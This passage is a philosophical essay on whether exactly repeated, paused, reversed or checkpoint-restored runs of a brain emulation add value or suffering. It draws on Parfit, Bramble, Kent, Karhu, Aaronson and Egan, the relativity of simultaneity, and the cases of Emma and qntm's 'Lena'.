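Bramble accepts that the rule applies to pains too. In a later paper, *Passé Pains*, he argues that a purely repeated pain no longer harms the sufferer in itself. He doesn't discuss the dilemma there, but the argument gives him a way to accept step 3.

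Bramble begins with people who feel pain without minding it. Adults, for example, don't mind the pain of a vaccination. After hundreds of flights, he can keep reading through turbulence that still feels uncomfortable. He thinks such people have recognized, perhaps without putting it into words, that these pains have become "objectively boring" and no longer make their lives worse.

It seems strange that an earlier pain could change how bad a later one is when both feel the same. Bramble replies that, strictly speaking, the harm to a person is that her life included some pain of that kind, not either pain itself. On this view, we should ask which kinds of pain the whole life contained rather than add up the badness of each occurrence.

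He responds to the thought that more pain must be worse by saying that we often fail to imagine pure repetition. Real suffering deepens over time, brings new pains such as despair, and crowds out pleasures. He suspects this is true even of animals in factory farms. He could say the same about Simon, because when we imagine endless suffering we imagine growing despair, which would be a new harm.

This may explain part of our reaction, but it doesn't apply to a re-execution. The second run brings no extra despair and deprives Alice of no pleasure. It is pure repetition, so if the two runs make up one life, Bramble has to say that an hour of agony in the second run does her no harm in itself.

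His examples of indifference don't support that verdict either. The turbulence seems harmless largely because the traveler no longer minds it. But Alice minds the pain in 2130 exactly as much as she did in 2030, because nothing from the earlier run has reached her to make her wiser or calmer about it.

### Repetition that nobody notices

Mary can remember yesterday's coffee and compare it with today's. Even if she doesn't, yesterday's cup has left traces in her memory and habits. An earlier run of Alice's simulation leaves no traces in her, so only someone outside it who has seen the logs could know that the later run is a repeat. *Loving the Eternal Recurrence* makes a similar point about Nietzsche's thought experiment: a person who desires her life gets to live it infinitely many times, and the repetitions "will seem just as new and exciting to you each time".

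Much of our dislike of repetition depends on noticing it. A thousandth performance of the same play sounds dreadful because we imagine sitting through it while remembering the other 999. Without the boredom, the staleness and the wish to be doing something else, it isn't obvious that anything bad for the spectator remains. Bramble thinks that variety matters for more than avoiding boredom, so his view requires that something bad does remain. But his suggestion that we sense when a pleasure has nothing new to offer can't apply to the Alice of 2130, for whom falling in love is as much of a discovery as it was in the earlier run.

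Bramble's theory is also in some tension with his reason for being a hedonist. He requires that something affect a person's experiences in order to benefit or harm her, because otherwise it doesn't "touch" her in the right way. Whether a program ran in 2030 makes no difference to what Alice feels in 2130, yet on his theory it could determine whether her happiness that year adds anything to her life. He can reply that the requirement concerns her whole life, which includes the earlier run. This makes the theory consistent, but anyone drawn to hedonism by the thought that unfelt facts can't matter to us will find the result odd.

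The theory therefore makes a difference to the second run only if the two runs form one long life. If the runs are separate lives, every pleasure in the second is new to the person who has it, and her life is as good for her as the first was for her predecessor. If one life is realized twice, there are no further pleasures to assess. Bramble leans towards this last account. He finds it tempting to say that two people whose experiences match from birth to death would be only one individual, because there would be only one stream of experiences.

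### Doubling the years to be lived

The dying woman whose brain goes into the scanner may care about both runs, since both will continue her life. Parfit describes a similar case, in which surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He argues that he would be neither of them, because one person can't be identical to two. But he also argues that this is nothing like death, since his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

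Parfit then considers whether division might be better than ordinary survival. The simplest reason he gives is "the doubling of the years to be lived". He might also want to be both a novelist and a philosopher, and each successor could take one career. But both would want to write the book he has been planning, and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. He concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others.

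If division is at best slightly better than survival, the extra lifetime it provides can't count for much, even though it sounds like an enormous benefit. Kent finds it surprising that Parfit doesn't explain why. He suggests that Parfit was inclined towards something close to replication futility, but adds that Parfit may have seen no need for a precise position, since his main aim was to show that division isn't a form of death.

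Kent's reading is possible, but the passage is weak evidence about repetition. Parfit's successors lead different lives, so if one successor's years of writing novels add little when another is spending the same years on philosophy, the reason can't be that the two sets of years are alike. Parfit was more likely measuring what a person loses by dividing, and by that measure one good successor is enough. That attitude would make Alice equally indifferent to an identical second run and to one in which everything went differently.

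Re-execution tests the value of the extra years more cleanly than division does, because the two Alices can't compete for a lover, waste effort on the same book, or divide two careers between them. The only thing the second run could offer the dying woman is 60 more years. Kent says that he might be happy to learn that he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but that he would feel muted gratitude at best if someone also promised to replicate that year exactly.

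Many people will share this reaction. A person looking forward to the year can imagine how it will feel, and the promise of a replica gives her nothing more to imagine. But the same would be true of a year of torture, and it is much less clear that she should have a muted reaction to a replica of that. The reaction may show only that anticipation is a poor way to judge whether a repeat adds value or harm.

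### An immortal without memory

Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who lived forever would have to either repeat the same things without remembering them or keep having new experiences until these became so alien that it's doubtful whether the being having them would still be the same person.

The choice arises because a mind with a limited range of states, like a closed program, must eventually repeat itself. Schwitzgebel estimates that range generously, allowing a brain a hundred trillion neurons, each with a hundred trillion distinguishable states, and counting any difference in a single neuron as a new experience. That gives about 10 to the power of 1.4 quadrillion possible states, a finite number. In a complete repeat, the mind also forgets that any of it has happened before.

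Schwitzgebel doubts that this is the immortality people hope for, though he has also defended the happy goldfish that forgets each circuit of its pool. He mentions an acquaintance whose mother had severe amnesia and kept begging to go to Las Vegas, complaining that she never got to go anymore. Her son took her, and on the day they returned she was begging to go again, with the same complaint.

Most of us would think that the trip was good for her and that another would be too, even if it were exactly like the last. But she remained recognizably the same woman, with the same love of Las Vegas, from one trip to the next. The looping immortal loses far more at the end of each lap, because she forgets everything she has learned and everyone she has come to love before the next lap begins. That next lap may delight whoever lives it, but it would do little to make the end of this one less like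 dying for the woman who reaches it.

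## Whether separation in time differs from separation in space

Suppose one machine runs Alice on Earth in 2030 while another runs her identically on a distant planet. Some people would count two experiences in this case, but only one if both runs took place on Earth a century apart, because running a program again seems like replaying a film. Others lean the opposite way, because two machines in perfect step seem to them like one machine with a spare, whereas a run that starts long after the other has ended is clearly something new.

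The first of these views has a problem when there are three runs. Suppose Alice runs on both planets in 2030 and on Earth again in 2130. If runs in different centuries share one experience, the 2130 run shares its experience with each of the 2030 runs. Those two runs must then share an experience with each other, which contradicts the view. A defender could answer that the later run shares an experience only with the earlier run on the same planet. That is consistent, but it makes the count of experiences depend on place as well as time, and it needs a separate justification.

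Someone could avoid this problem by counting three experiences but holding that a repeat in time is worth less than a copy in space. This view is consistent, so the question is whether there is any reason to believe it.

### Kent's case for parity

Kent first removes two practical differences between running Alice's life in parallel and in series. One is the risk that later runs never happen, which he excludes by stipulating that every run will finish. Without that stipulation, if there were a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends all computing, three 60-year runs would produce an expected 2.83 completed lives in parallel and 2.66 in series.

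The other difference is that we may care less about people in the far future because we share fewer memories and attitudes with them. This doesn't apply to Alice. Her scan dates from our own time, so she starts with the same thoughts whenever the machine runs her, and nothing from the later world reaches her.

Setting these aside, Kent finds it hard to see why it should matter whether the value comes within one lifetime or over several in a row. He grants that copies in space and repeats in time could conceivably differ in some fundamental way. But he thinks we understand our sense of time's flow even less well than we understand consciousness, so it gives us no firm facts to refute parity between the two.

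This only puts the burden of proof on the other side, but in two footnotes Kent adds a more positive argument from relativity.

### The same two runs, in series and in parallel

According to special relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Imagine two sites, A and B, that are at rest relative to each other and 60 light-seconds apart. (A light-second is the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 kilometers.) Both run the same 10-second program, but B starts 30 seconds after A.

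An observer who travels from A towards B at a fraction v of the speed of light gives an event at time t and distance x from A the time

t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²).

For an observer moving at half the speed of light, the run at B starts at (30 − 0.5 × 60) / √0.75 = 0 seconds, so the two runs start together. The table gives the start and end of each run in seconds, and also covers the case where B is only 10 light-seconds away.

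| Observer | Run at A | Run at B, 60 light-seconds away | Run at B, 10 light-seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 to 10 | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Half the speed of light | 0 to 11.5 | 0 to 11.5 | 28.9 to 40.4 |
| 0.8 of the speed of light | 0 to 16.7 | −30 to −13.3 | 36.7 to 53.3 |

The observers have already corrected these times for how long light takes to reach them, so the differences are not an illusion. With the sites 60 light-seconds apart, the runs are in series for one observer, in parallel for another, and in series in the reverse order for a third. Anyone who values parallel runs more than runs in series must say which observer's description counts.

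Aaronson raises the same difficulty about a familiar puzzle, in which you agree to a painless death provided a perfect copy of you appears on Mars. You might insist that the copy be running before the original dies. Aaronson asks in whose frame of reference this must be true. If Mars is ten light-minutes away and the copy wakes five minutes before the death, an observer flying fast enough from Mars towards Earth will find that the death came first.

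Some events still have a fixed order in relativity, though. When B is only 10 light-seconds away, light from the start of the run at A reaches B 20 seconds before the run there starts. Every observer then finds that the run at B starts after the run at A does, by at least 28.3 seconds. The order of two runs on Earth a century apart is fixed in the same way, so no possible observer could find that the runs of 2030 and 2130 are parallel.

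Someone who wants to treat time and space differently can count two runs as separated in time if a signal from one could reach the other, and as separated in space if it couldn't. All observers agree about whether it could.

Kent asks what could happen to the value of the runs at this line. Each moment at B comes 30 seconds after the matching moment at A, so the line falls at 30 light-seconds. If the line affected value, the second run would be worth more or less with B 29 light-seconds away than with B 31 light-seconds away, even though every step of both programs would be the same and Alice would feel no different. The result is even odder if the line affects the number of experiences. As Kent says, a single set of experiences would have to split when one run crossed the line and recombine if it crossed back.

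A third run creates a contradiction here too. Suppose that A runs the program at 0 seconds and again at 30 seconds, and that B, 60 light-seconds away, runs it at 15 seconds. No signal can pass between B's run and either of A's. If runs that no signal can connect share one experience, B's run shares its experience with both of A's, so A's two runs also share one. But a signal can pass from A's first run to the second, so the same view counts them as two experiences. Neither view that counts one experience for one kind of separation and two for the other is consistent, unless the count also depends on something besides whether a signal can pass between the runs.

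### Could something else mark the difference?

All observers agree on the square of the time between two events minus the square of the distance between them. The jump in value would disappear if the value of a repeat fell smoothly as this number rose. In the example, the number is −2,700 when the sites are 60 light-seconds apart, 0 at 30 light-seconds and 800 at 10.

The spacetime interval groups runs strangely, however. It is almost zero for a copy that runs at the same moment in the next room, and zero for one that starts a hundred years later on a planet a hundred light-years away. A discount that varied smoothly with the interval would avoid the jump, but it would have to treat those two copies alike and treat a copy that starts tomorrow in the next room differently. It's hard to think of any reason to care about the interval.

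A more promising idea is that the line matters because it marks where one run can influence another. Perhaps actual influence is what counts, as when a later run starts from a state that the earlier one stored. Suppose the machine of 2030 saved a copy of its starting state, and in 2130 an archivist has both this copy and the original scan, which are identical. If influence lowers the value of a repeat, the new run's value depends on which file the archivist uses. A machine on another planet could also start from a state that the first machine sent by radio, so the distinction isn't really between time and space.

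Causal connection is more plausible as a condition on what a person has reason to look forward to. Karhu (2022), in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?*, imagines learning that you will be vaporized in your sleep tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. To many people this seems nearly as bad as death, because nothing about the duplicate depends on you. Now suppose you learn instead that you are the duplicate, and the person whose life you remember was vaporized last night. That is unsettling, but Karhu finds it much less bad. He suggests that self-interested concern follows chains of dependence forward in time but not backward.

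On this view too, the dying woman whose brain goes into the scanner has a stake in both of Alice's runs, while the 81-year-old at the end of the first run has none in the second. But she would also have none in a copy running beside her in the same room. The dependence determines who can look forward to a run, whether the runs are parallel or in series.

Some philosophers hold that only the present is real. On this view, two parallel copies would exist together, but two runs in series would never both exist. The view fits badly with relativity, because the observers in the table disagree about what is happening now. If only the present is real, they also disagree about what is real, unless one observer's present is privileged. A privileged frame might exist and be undetectable, but nothing in special relativity picks one out.

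Even if the present is privileged, the view that the past is unreal wouldn't help someone who wants to discount the run of 2130. That run was supposed to be worth less because the earlier one exists. If the past is unreal, then by 2130 there is no earlier run for it to repeat, so it should count in full. They can reply that it is still true that Alice ran in 2030, but if that truth is enough to lower the later run's value, the argument doesn't depend on the past being unreal.

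### Pain that is over

The feeling that runs in sequence differ from runs side by side has a more ordinary source, which Parfit calls the *bias towards the future*. He imagines waking in a hospital where patients stay conscious during a painful operation and then take a drug that makes them forget it. His nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which one. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. He hopes he suffered for ten hours yesterday, as most people would.

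His preference doesn't depend on the amnesia. In a second version, he remembers yesterday's pain but not how long it lasted. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has one more to come. He still prefers to have had the five hours.

Someone who thinks about Alice in 2110, between her two runs, will probably feel something similar. One hour of agony is over and the other lies ahead, so they seem unequal, whereas simultaneous agonies on two planets would not. If the bias is justified, perhaps a finished run matters less than a future one.

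Parfit argues that our inability to affect the past doesn't justify caring less about past pain than future pain, because we also can't affect some of the future. A prisoner who knows he can't avoid being tortured this afternoon doesn't regard the torture as if it were already over.

Another possible justification is that time passes, so that future pains approach while past ones recede. People who deny that time passes think "now" works like "here" and only picks out the speaker's position. If they are right, a pain's being past is rather like its being far away, which seems a poor reason to care less about it. Parfit doesn't try to settle whether time passes. He argues that if its passage made past pain unimportant, it should do so for everybody's pain, but we don't treat other people's past pain as unimportant.

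Parfit imagines that he is in exile and hears that his dying mother faces months of suffering that no drug can relieve. The next day he learns that the suffering has already happened and that she is dead. He thinks he would be hardly less distressed, even if she had enjoyed a month without pain before she died. He is indifferent to his own past agonies, provided the memories aren't painful, but not to hers. For anyone deciding about Alice in 2130, the woman who suffered in the first run is like the mother, because she is someone else and is no longer there to be indifferent to her past suffering.

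Karhu offers a neater test. Amy had five hours of pain in an operation yesterday and will have five more tomorrow. Betty will have four hours today and five tomorrow. One dose of a drug can take an hour off tomorrow's operation for one of them. Karhu expects almost everyone to give it to Amy, whose total is ten hours against Betty's nine. If past pain didn't count, Betty would have the stronger claim, with nine hours still to come against Amy's five.

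The evidence about ordinary people is more mixed. Karhu cites several experiments in which most participants wanted a third party's bad experiences to be in the past, and an earlier one in which people were mostly neutral about the timing. He thinks participants in the later experiments may have adopted the preferences they assumed the other person had, which seems a reasonable guess.

The bias also tracks the wrong kind of time for this question, because it follows the order of a person's own experiences rather than calendar dates. Karhu asks how you would feel if tomorrow you had to travel back to the year 1350 and undergo ten hours of excruciating pain. You would presumably dread it as much as ten hours of pain in the present, even though on the calendar it happened centuries ago. Now suppose that you suffered the ten hours in your youth and have since moved to the fourteenth century,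 so that on the calendar the pain is still to come. Karhu would hardly mind, though he admits to a slight discomfort that "in a way it will come again".

He concludes that we care about whether a pain lies ahead of us within our own lives, not its date. Alice's two runs differ only in date. In both, her hour of agony at 50 is ahead of her at 40 and behind her at 60. The bias gives her the same attitudes in both runs and no reason to rank one below the other.

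Philosophers disagree about whether future bias is rational. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* argues that it isn't, because of how it affects trade-offs between pleasures or pains and other goods. Kauppinen replies in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* that counterexamples to the bias justify only a more limited rejection of it. Phillips (2021) argues in *Why future-bias isn't rationally evaluable* that future-biased preferences can't be called rational or irrational.

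Counting Alice's first run for less than her second would be odd whichever side is right. In 2020 both runs are in the future, in 2110 only the second is, and in 2200 neither is. The runs seem equal, then unequal, then equal again, although all that has changed is whether each is past or future. We would expect this if our bias toward the future explains the intuition but doesn't tell us what the runs are worth.

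### One run with a gap in it

Two parts of a single run can also be a century apart, since pausing a program doesn't repeat any of its steps. If a machine running the two-digit program computes 01 in 2030, 11 in 2080 and 10 in 2130, it applies its rule three times, compared with six times if it completes a run and then re-executes it.

The same way of counting applies to an hour of pain. If the machine computes the first half hour in 2030 and the second in 2130, the result is one hour of pain. If Duplication is true, computing the whole hour in both years produces two hours, and computing the first half hour in both years but the second only once produces an hour and a half. All three cases contain a gap of about a century, so the length of the gap can't determine the amount of pain, which depends instead on how often the machine computes each step.

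The gap in time seems unlikely to matter to the person inside. Karhu compares being deep-frozen for a day with being deep-frozen for a hundred years. In both cases, you feel as though no time has passed, and you wake to ten hours of excruciating pain. He predicts that almost nobody would care how long the freeze lasted, setting aside such things as outliving their friends. Solé thinks a complete stop ends one consciousness and starts another. That might give you a reason to fear the freeze, but it would apply to both freezes and wouldn't change the number of painful hours.

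Every digital run contains small gaps, because a processor's memory doesn't change between updates. In *Permutation City*, Egan's (1994) novel about people who have software copies made of themselves, a Copy runs seventeen times slower than a brain, so ten seconds of its life take nearly three minutes. Aaronson mentions a more extreme case, in which each person on Earth simulates one neuron of your brain by passing pieces of paper around, and one second of your thought takes several years. Anyone who thinks a long enough pause would spoil the experience has to say roughly how long, and the program's states give no basis for choosing a length.

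### How far can the pieces scatter?

If pauses don't matter, perhaps timing and order don't matter either. Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* follows this thought until it becomes absurd. In the story, scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and give it pleasant experiences. A drunken watchman accidentally splits it in two. The scientists consider joining the halves with wires, but signals would take too long to cross. So they fit each half with a device that plays the impulses the other half would have sent.

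The halves no longer depend on each other, so they can sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town, and one can go through its part of an experience today and the other tomorrow. As the scientists give up nearness, then causal connection, then synchronization, a worried colleague, Cassander, asks each time whether they have given up something an experience requires. The others reply that neither half could register the difference.

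Ten centuries later each neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. One attendant, Spoilar, realizes that if place and timing are irrelevant, a single neuron of each kind, firing once, is enough for every possible experience. Ordinary heads already contain all those firings, so the project is pointless. Worse, his own experiences might consist of nothing more than scattered firings like these, in which case he would have no reason to believe in the physiology that led him to this conclusion.

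If Spoilar's reasoning were sound, a second run of Alice would add nothing, but neither would the first. The scientists must therefore have given up something that matters, probably causal connection. When a machine pauses for fifty years, the saved file preserves that connection, and the next state still comes from the previous one by the usual rule. When the scientists play prepared impulses into half a brain, the other half no longer affects it. Causal dependence may therefore be what joins many steps into one run, even though it doesn't affect how much a separate run is worth.

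In Egan's novel, a machine computes the states of a run out of order. It first produces the Copy's state at the end of the next ten seconds, including memories of those seconds, and then works backwards through the states in between. The Copy notices nothing unusual. *Dust*, a reader's critique of the novel, objects that nobody could calculate that final state without first calculating the states that lead up to it.

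In *The Dust Theory*, his later answers to readers, Egan agrees that this would almost certainly be impossible. He wrote the scene to dramatize the idea that the arrangement of the states in time or space shouldn't affect the Copy's experience. He suggests that a workable version would calculate the intermediate states in some disguised encoding to find the final one, and then produce the ordinary versions of the states in any order.

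With this repair, the machine goes through the ten seconds in the right order before the backward pass begins. If the disguised computation is conscious, the Copy has already experienced his ten seconds, and the backward pass is at best a repeat. If that pass only copies out states the machine has already found, it is closer to reading back a recording. Either way, the Copy ends in the same state with the same memories, so we can't learn from his report whether the backward pass contained any experience. Egan concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the starting state fixes the result.

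He has also heard the objection that a series of states is conscious only if each one causes the next. He replies that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. This doesn't answer the objection, because those correlations could include what would have happened if the system had been in a different state, which is what distinguishes a computation from a recording.

Egan doesn't take the dust theory very seriously, on empirical grounds. If every scattered arrangement of states that contained an observer were enough for a mind, he argues, arrangements in which the observer is surrounded by chaos would outnumber orderly ones by billions to one. We find ourselves in a world with simple, uniform laws, which is strong evidence that scattered states are not enough. If so, the hour of pain in 2130 doesn't exist unless a machine goes through the matching states, even if those states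 are scattered through the universe.

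## Restoring an emulation from a checkpoint

Loading a checkpoint overwrites the machine's memory with a stored state. An emulation's memories, its mood and the simulated clock on its wall all return to the saved moment, and no trace of the time since then remains in it. It can learn about the restore only if somebody tells it, which would be a new input.

An operator can use the same checkpoint to repeat an hour exactly, by supplying the same inputs again, or to replace that hour with a different one.

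### The three-hour ledger

Suppose an operator saves Alice's state at ten o'clock on a simulated morning. She then has a painful hour. The operator restores her and reruns the hour with the same inputs, then restores her once more and gives her a pleasant hour in a garden. She carries on with her day from there. If asked what she did between ten and eleven, she will sincerely describe the garden.

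The table gives three ways to total the morning, assuming that the painful hour is worth −100 and the pleasant one 40.

| What counts | Hours | Painful hours | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 3 | 2 | −160 |
| Each distinct hour, once | 2 | 1 | −60 |
| Only the hour that Alice remembers | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Unification and Equal Value both support the middle row. Under Unification, the two painful runs share one hour of experience, while under Equal Value there are two such hours but the second makes nothing worse. Neither view supports the bottom row, which would be correct only if restoring Alice undid what happened to her, so that the morning contained no pain.

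This view makes the total depend on the order of the hours. If the operator had run the garden first and one of the painful hours last, Alice would remember only pain, and the morning would be worth −100 instead of 40, although the machine would have run the same three hours.

It is much simpler to say that Alice was in pain in 2030 and that the restore removed her memory of it than to say that the restore undid the pain. If it undid the pain, the past would depend on what people later do with files. Suppose the operator kept a copy of Alice's state from the end of the first painful hour, and an archivist loads it in 2130. This Alice remembers the pain vividly. Either her memory is false, though it came about in the ordinary way from an hour that the machine ran, or loading the file put the pain back into 2030.

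### Pain without memory

Some sedatives, such as midazolam, can stop a patient from forming memories without relieving pain. Suppose a surgeon gives a patient enough of such a drug to block her memory but no painkiller, and she screams for an hour and afterwards recalls nothing. Almost everyone would think that the surgeon had put her through an hour of agony. But if only remembered hours counted, a painkiller would not have benefited her, and a surgeon short of time could reasonably leave it out.

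The patient may be left with a hoarse throat, raised stress hormones and a dread of hospitals that she can't explain, whereas a restore leaves nothing behind. A defender of undoing might say this makes the comparison unfair, but it's hard to see how removing every trace of the operation could change what she felt during it. Soothing her throat at noon doesn't change what she felt at a quarter past ten, and neither does removing the dread. A patient who died during the operation would have no memories of it either, and nobody would conclude that it hadn't hurt.

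One prominent proposal, from Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), is to judge how people treat virtual animals by analogy with their biological counterparts. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. A researcher who pinched a living mouse and then gave it an amnesia drug would still have hurt it. By analogy, a researcher who pinches an emulated mouse and then restores it from an earlier checkpoint has hurt it too.

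Restoring Alice after the painful hour can still do some good. If the hour would have left her frightened for a week, loading the checkpoint spares her that week, but the hour still counts toward the total suffering.

Restoring an emulation from a checkpoint also makes her testimony unreliable. If the operator restores her after every painful hour and lets her continue only after pleasant ones, she could go through 99 painful hours for each pleasant one and remember an unbroken series of pleasant hours. If an inspector asked how the operator treats her, she would describe only those. The inspector could learn about the painful hours only from records kept outside the emulation, such as logs of when the operator loaded a checkpoint and which inputs followed.

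### Running a mind backwards

An operator could also return Alice to ten o'clock by running her program in reverse, if it is *reversible*, meaning that its current state and last input determine its previous state. The two-digit program from the first section is reversible. Its previous y equals its current x, and its previous x is 1 if exactly one of the current y and the last input is 1. Starting from 10, with the three inputs of 1, stepping back gives 11, then 01, then 00, which retraces the whole run. The three-digit program that loops isn't reversible, because 001 could have come from either 000 or 100.

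Quantum computers run subroutines backwards to clear leftover data that would otherwise stop the branches of the computation from interfering with one another as needed. Aaronson asks what a simulated person would experience if such a subroutine simulated their brain. During the backward pass, the person might have the same experience again, have one that differs somehow because it is reversed in time, or have none because the two passes cancel out.

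Suppose the operator reverses each of Alice's painful hours instead of reloading the checkpoint. The machine then runs a painful hour forward, backward, forward and backward before it gets to the garden. Alice has four painful hours if the backward passes hurt as much as the forward ones, and none if the passes cancel out. An operator who reverses the program hoping to cancel her pain might double it. Reloading the checkpoint avoids this risk because the machine goes straight to the saved state without passing through the states in between.

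Halfway through the backward pass, Alice is in exactly the state she was in at half past ten in the forward pass. She remembers the first half hour and knows nothing of the second, so she can't notice that anything is running backwards. If what she feels at each moment depends only on her state at that moment, the backward hour hurts in the same way as the forward one. But if experience depends on one state bringing about the next, the direction could matter, because in the backward pass her scream leads to the burn. We can't tell from ordinary life how that would feel, or whether it would feel like anything.

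Running the hour backward would literally undo it only if the two passes cancelled out, so that the forward hour disappeared too. A participant in the online discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a case that counts against such cancellation. A simulated person, also named Alice, keeps producing waste information, which the machine stores in a compartment called Alice's Room. A quantum coin toss then decides what happens. On one result, the contents of the room escape into outer space, and nobody can ever reverse the computation. On the other, the machine runs Alice and her room back to where they began.

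The same events happen in both cases until the toss. The participant concludes that it makes no sense to say Alice was conscious in one and not in the other. If that is right, a later reversal can't cancel an hour Alice has already experienced.

Another participant says that after a complete reversal the universe looks as though the computation had never happened. But that describes only what is left afterwards, and the same could be said of Alice's memory after an ordinary restore. The reply is weaker for a quantum computer than for surgery, because on some interpretations of quantum mechanics an event that leaves no record anywhere has no definite outcome.

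### Must a conscious process be irreversible?

Aaronson explores a view that avoids the puzzle about reversal. He suggests that a conscious system may have to take part in the arrow of time by constantly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that nothing will undo. This happens through *decoherence*, in which quantum alternatives can no longer interfere because information about them has leaked into the surroundings. If a machine later reverses a computation completely, no information has leaked, so on this view nobody was conscious during the computation or its reversal.

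Aaronson doesn't claim to know that this view is correct, and says he has no first-principles argument for it that he finds convincing. He recommends taking it seriously because it would resolve so many puzzles together. The case of Alice's Room shows a drawback, since whether Alice was in pain this morning could depend on a coin that someone tosses this afternoon. The participant who devised the case proposes a more modest condition. Alice's operations need only be irreversible for her, and they are, because she can't take back what she has put into the room. She then counts as conscious while the computation runs forward, whatever happens later.

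Irreversibility alone wouldn't exclude emulations on ordinary computers, which constantly discard information. Loading a checkpoint is itself irreversible if nobody has saved the state it replaces. But Aaronson also distinguishes systems by whether they have a "clean digital abstraction layer", a description that an outsider could obtain without destroying the system and that predicts its behavior very well, with quantum effects appearing only as random noise. A Geiger counter has such a layer, even though it also amplifies microscopic events. Aaronson considers it an open question whether an animal brain has one.

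An emulation with a checkpoint has such a layer, because the stored digits and the inputs fix everything it will do. If a conscious system can't have one, then no mind that an operator can save and restore exactly is conscious, and Alice has no painful hours to count. This argument is a reason to reject the assumption that each run is conscious, so it doesn't help someone who accepts that assumption and wants to know what the second painful hour adds.

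### The lost interval

A restore takes away whatever Alice has gained since the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is an hour old, the loss is like forgetting an evening. If it is thirty years old, she loses the friends she made in those years, everything she learned and her plans. The person who wakes never knew any of it, so for the older Alice the restore is hard to distinguish from death.

BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of the software remain, and whether deleting copy after copy would respect its dignity. A checkpoint offers only weak comfort here, because it is identical to Alice as she was when the operator saved her and preserves nothing that happened to her after that.

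Unlike a fresh start, exact repetition can recover the woman that a restore deleted. If the operator restores Alice from the checkpoint and supplies the same inputs from a log, she ends the second run in the same state as the first, with the same friends and plans. But this requires running the interval again. If it contained an hour of agony, recovering her means another hour of agony, unless the repeated hour adds nothing bad. If the operator had saved her state just before the restore, someone could load her directly without repeating the interval.

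In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) doubt that saving backups solves the moral problem of deleting emulations. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and trains to serve human purposes. OpenMind routinely deletes copies of her, and Bradley and Saad argue that this destroys persons. Saving backups would at best reduce that wrong by increasing another, since OpenMind would be creating more Emmas for its own ends. They also ask when the company should make a backup, and what would stop it from eventually destroying the backups too.

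### Working from one saved moment

OpenMind restores Emma for commercial reasons. Her performance drops sharply after about a hundred subjective years without a reset, and running her while she sleeps costs money. So the company keeps rolling her back to earlier, more productive states. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Bradley and Saad cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman for the rollbacks, and *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations, for the nap and the vacation.

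One stage of her testing lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two years of ordinary time. If no stretch lasts longer than a century, that stage takes at least 100,000 stretches. They needn't be exact repeats, because OpenMind keeps changing her tasks and her mind. But a worker who starts every stretch fresh from the same vacation may never get another.

A pleasant checkpoint doesn't make restoring an emulation harmless, and good hours don't necessarily make up for bad ones. Bradley and Saad argue that offsetting doesn't in general erase a wrong, and that it can't transfer between lives. Someone who steals from you doesn't repair the wrong by giving a stranger a generous present. In Alice's case, the operator deleted the states in which the painful hours ended, and started the garden hour from the checkpoint. If these are separate branches of her life, nobody who went through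 the pain experienced the garden. The garden still adds 40 to the value of the morning, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the pain.

Emma's consent wouldn't settle the matter either. The process that shapes her willingness to work begins before she can agree to it. Her consent would also have to be informed, but OpenMind constantly deceives her about where she is and what is happening to her. Her psychology also changes so much that agreeing at one point doesn't guarantee she would agree later.

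Checkpoints make the problem worse, because an emulation restored from one doesn't remember any refusal she gave after it was saved. Suppose an operator asks a restored emulation to do a dull job and she says no. The operator can reload the checkpoint and ask more warmly, then reload it again and mention a bonus, until some wording gets a yes. A human employee who had refused nineteen times would know that someone was wearing her down. The emulation hears each request as the first, while the operator has learned from all nineteen refusals. If she says yes the twentieth time, her answer is sincere, but it's weak evidence that she would agree to the arrangement if she knew about it. Ten agreements to exactly the same request are no better evidence than one, because the answers are bound to match.

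An operator who repeatedly restores an emulation from one checkpoint can learn how she reacts to almost anything, but the emulation can never learn from any of it. This gives her a reason to care about repeated use of the checkpoint, even if every hour is pleasant. An exact re-execution doesn't give the operator this advantage, because the operator learns nothing new from it. If the repeated hour is pleasant and takes nothing from anyone, it is much less clear that the emulation has a complaint.

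### "Lena"

The writer qntm's short story "Lena" (2021) is written as an encyclopedia article about a brain scan. Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate, has his brain scanned in 2031, which produces the first human brain image that anyone can run. By the time of the article, people have copied the image widely and use it for routine labor. Its copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years in total.

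Part of the image's appeal is the mood in which it starts. Most later scans wake up disoriented and soon panic, but Acevedo's wakes up excited and cooperative, because he was pleased to take part in the experiment and expected interesting things to follow. Every copy begins with the goodwill he felt one afternoon in 2031. Users don't have to earn that goodwill, and they can't exhaust it, because each new copy has no memory of how badly an earlier copy's working life went.

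Most of these runs aren't exact repeats, because different jobs supply different inputs. Someone who thinks exact repeats add nothing would still have to count nearly all of those 152 billion years. Only the opening moments could match across many copies, if users greeted them in the same way.

Acevedo agreed to the scan, and his copies might be said to have inherited that agreement, but the living Acevedo later found out how others were using the image and came to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life. He wanted every copy deleted. A copy started from the original file can't know this unless somebody tells it, and a user who wants a cheerful worker has good reason not to. Asking a new copy whether it is willing to begin would only show what Acevedo thought in 2031, before he knew what he was agreeing to.

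## Re-running a simulation that suffers

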